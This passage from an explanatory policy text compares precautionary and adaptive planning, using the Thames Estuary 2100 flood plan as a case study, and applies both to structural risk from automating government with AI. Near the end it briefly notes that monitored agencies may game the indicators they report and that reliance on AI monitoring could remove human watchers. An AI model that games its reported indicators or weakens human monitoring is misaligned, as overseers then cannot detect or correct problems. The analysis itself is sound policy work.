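The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, contains a weak one: governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to that, but it gives little guidance. In the structural risk example, either preparing or acting today would satisfy it.

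A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. This can rule out every option. The principle forbids automating the benefits agency, which might contribute to a permanent loss of human influence. It also forbids strict limits on AI, which might entrench state control or cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Keeping everything as it is fails the same test, because some people already suffer while they wait for slow decisions. Sunstein is the best-known critic of the principle on these grounds. In practice, people usually apply it to the danger they have noticed and overlook the dangers of the remedy.

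The principle is clearer when one side's worst outcome is plainly more permanent than the other's. A pilot that the agency can end next month warrants less caution than dismissing every caseworker, and a rule with a review date warrants less than a new emergency power. Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm from AI could be nearly existential. They also treat regulation as a real option, which a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as it learns more. Combining the two ideas avoids the contradiction, though the government still has to decide how cautious to be.

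### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Adaptive planning is a method for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities. Planners set out several sequences of measures, called pathways, and decide in advance what they will monitor and when they would switch from one pathway to another. One example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the surrounding estuary from tidal floods.

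The original plan used an estimate of 90 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100 but could be adapted to up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The favoured pathways for the end of the century were to upgrade the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, or to build a new barrier further downstream.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring, describes how the plan sets its deadlines. The agency closes the barrier when a high tide would otherwise overflow the river walls upstream. As the sea rises, it has to close the barrier more often, which leaves less time for maintenance, so it set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The upstream walls have to be raised by the time the agency projects that closures will exceed that limit. If the sea rises faster than expected,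 the deadline comes earlier, but the planned height of the walls stays the same. A very large change in the projections would be a reason to switch pathways.

The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes made in the first full update, in 2023. The deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040. The costs and benefits of the barrier options had become much closer, so the agency stopped favouring two of them and kept every option open.

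Even so, the plan may be moving too slowly. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070, because it closes more often than expected. A replacement could take 30 years to build. If so, a decision in 2040 would produce a new barrier in 2070, 10 to 20 years after the current one may need replacing. Construction would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060. Even with regular reviews, a government can act too late if it doesn't allow for a long lead time.

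Cost and the need for landowners' cooperation are further obstacles. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports that a replacement barrier could cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates. Some officials doubt that the work on the upstream defences is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. According to the same press reports, the agency expects closures to reach the limit of 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for that work.

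### Why sea level is easier to monitor than influence

The Thames planners have a good main indicator in sea level. A tide gauge at Southend-on-Sea shows that the sea rose about 15 centimetres relative to the land between 1911 and 2018. The rise averaged 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole period and 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The measurement has an agreed unit and a long record, and the planners can see that the walls must be higher without knowing why the sea is rising.

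Flood planners have a range of official projections for sea level rise. The Environment Agency chose to plan for the highest, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and to test the plan against others. This is a practical way to decide how cautious to be. No similar range of projections exists for human influence over the state, and the existing indicators are weak.

Even the Thames data are hard to interpret beyond sea level. The number of barrier closures varies so much that by 2020 it showed no statistically significant increase. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but more than ten times in only two other years. Because the limit applies to the average, that one year did not trigger an expensive response. River flows were also mostly higher than 30 years earlier, and the agency could not tell whether this was a lasting change or chance. A government trying to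 track political influence should expect more difficulty than a flood authority has with closures and river flows.

Structural risk differs from sea-level rise in two other ways that make it harder to plan for. An agency that knows which figures will trigger a rule can change how it reports them, and a government that relies on AI for its monitoring could lose the people who would notice a problem.

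The method still works for parts of structural risk that people can count. For example, the benefits agency needs 200 trained caseworkers to rebuild its workforce within a year. If it has 1,000 now and loses 100 a year, it will reach that limit in eight years. If a rule to stop the losses takes two years to adopt, the government must decide by year six. Now suppose that in year two the agency has 800 caseworkers left, but reviewers expect it to lose 200 a year from then on. It will reach the same limit in year five, so the government must decide by year three, which leaves it one year instead of four.
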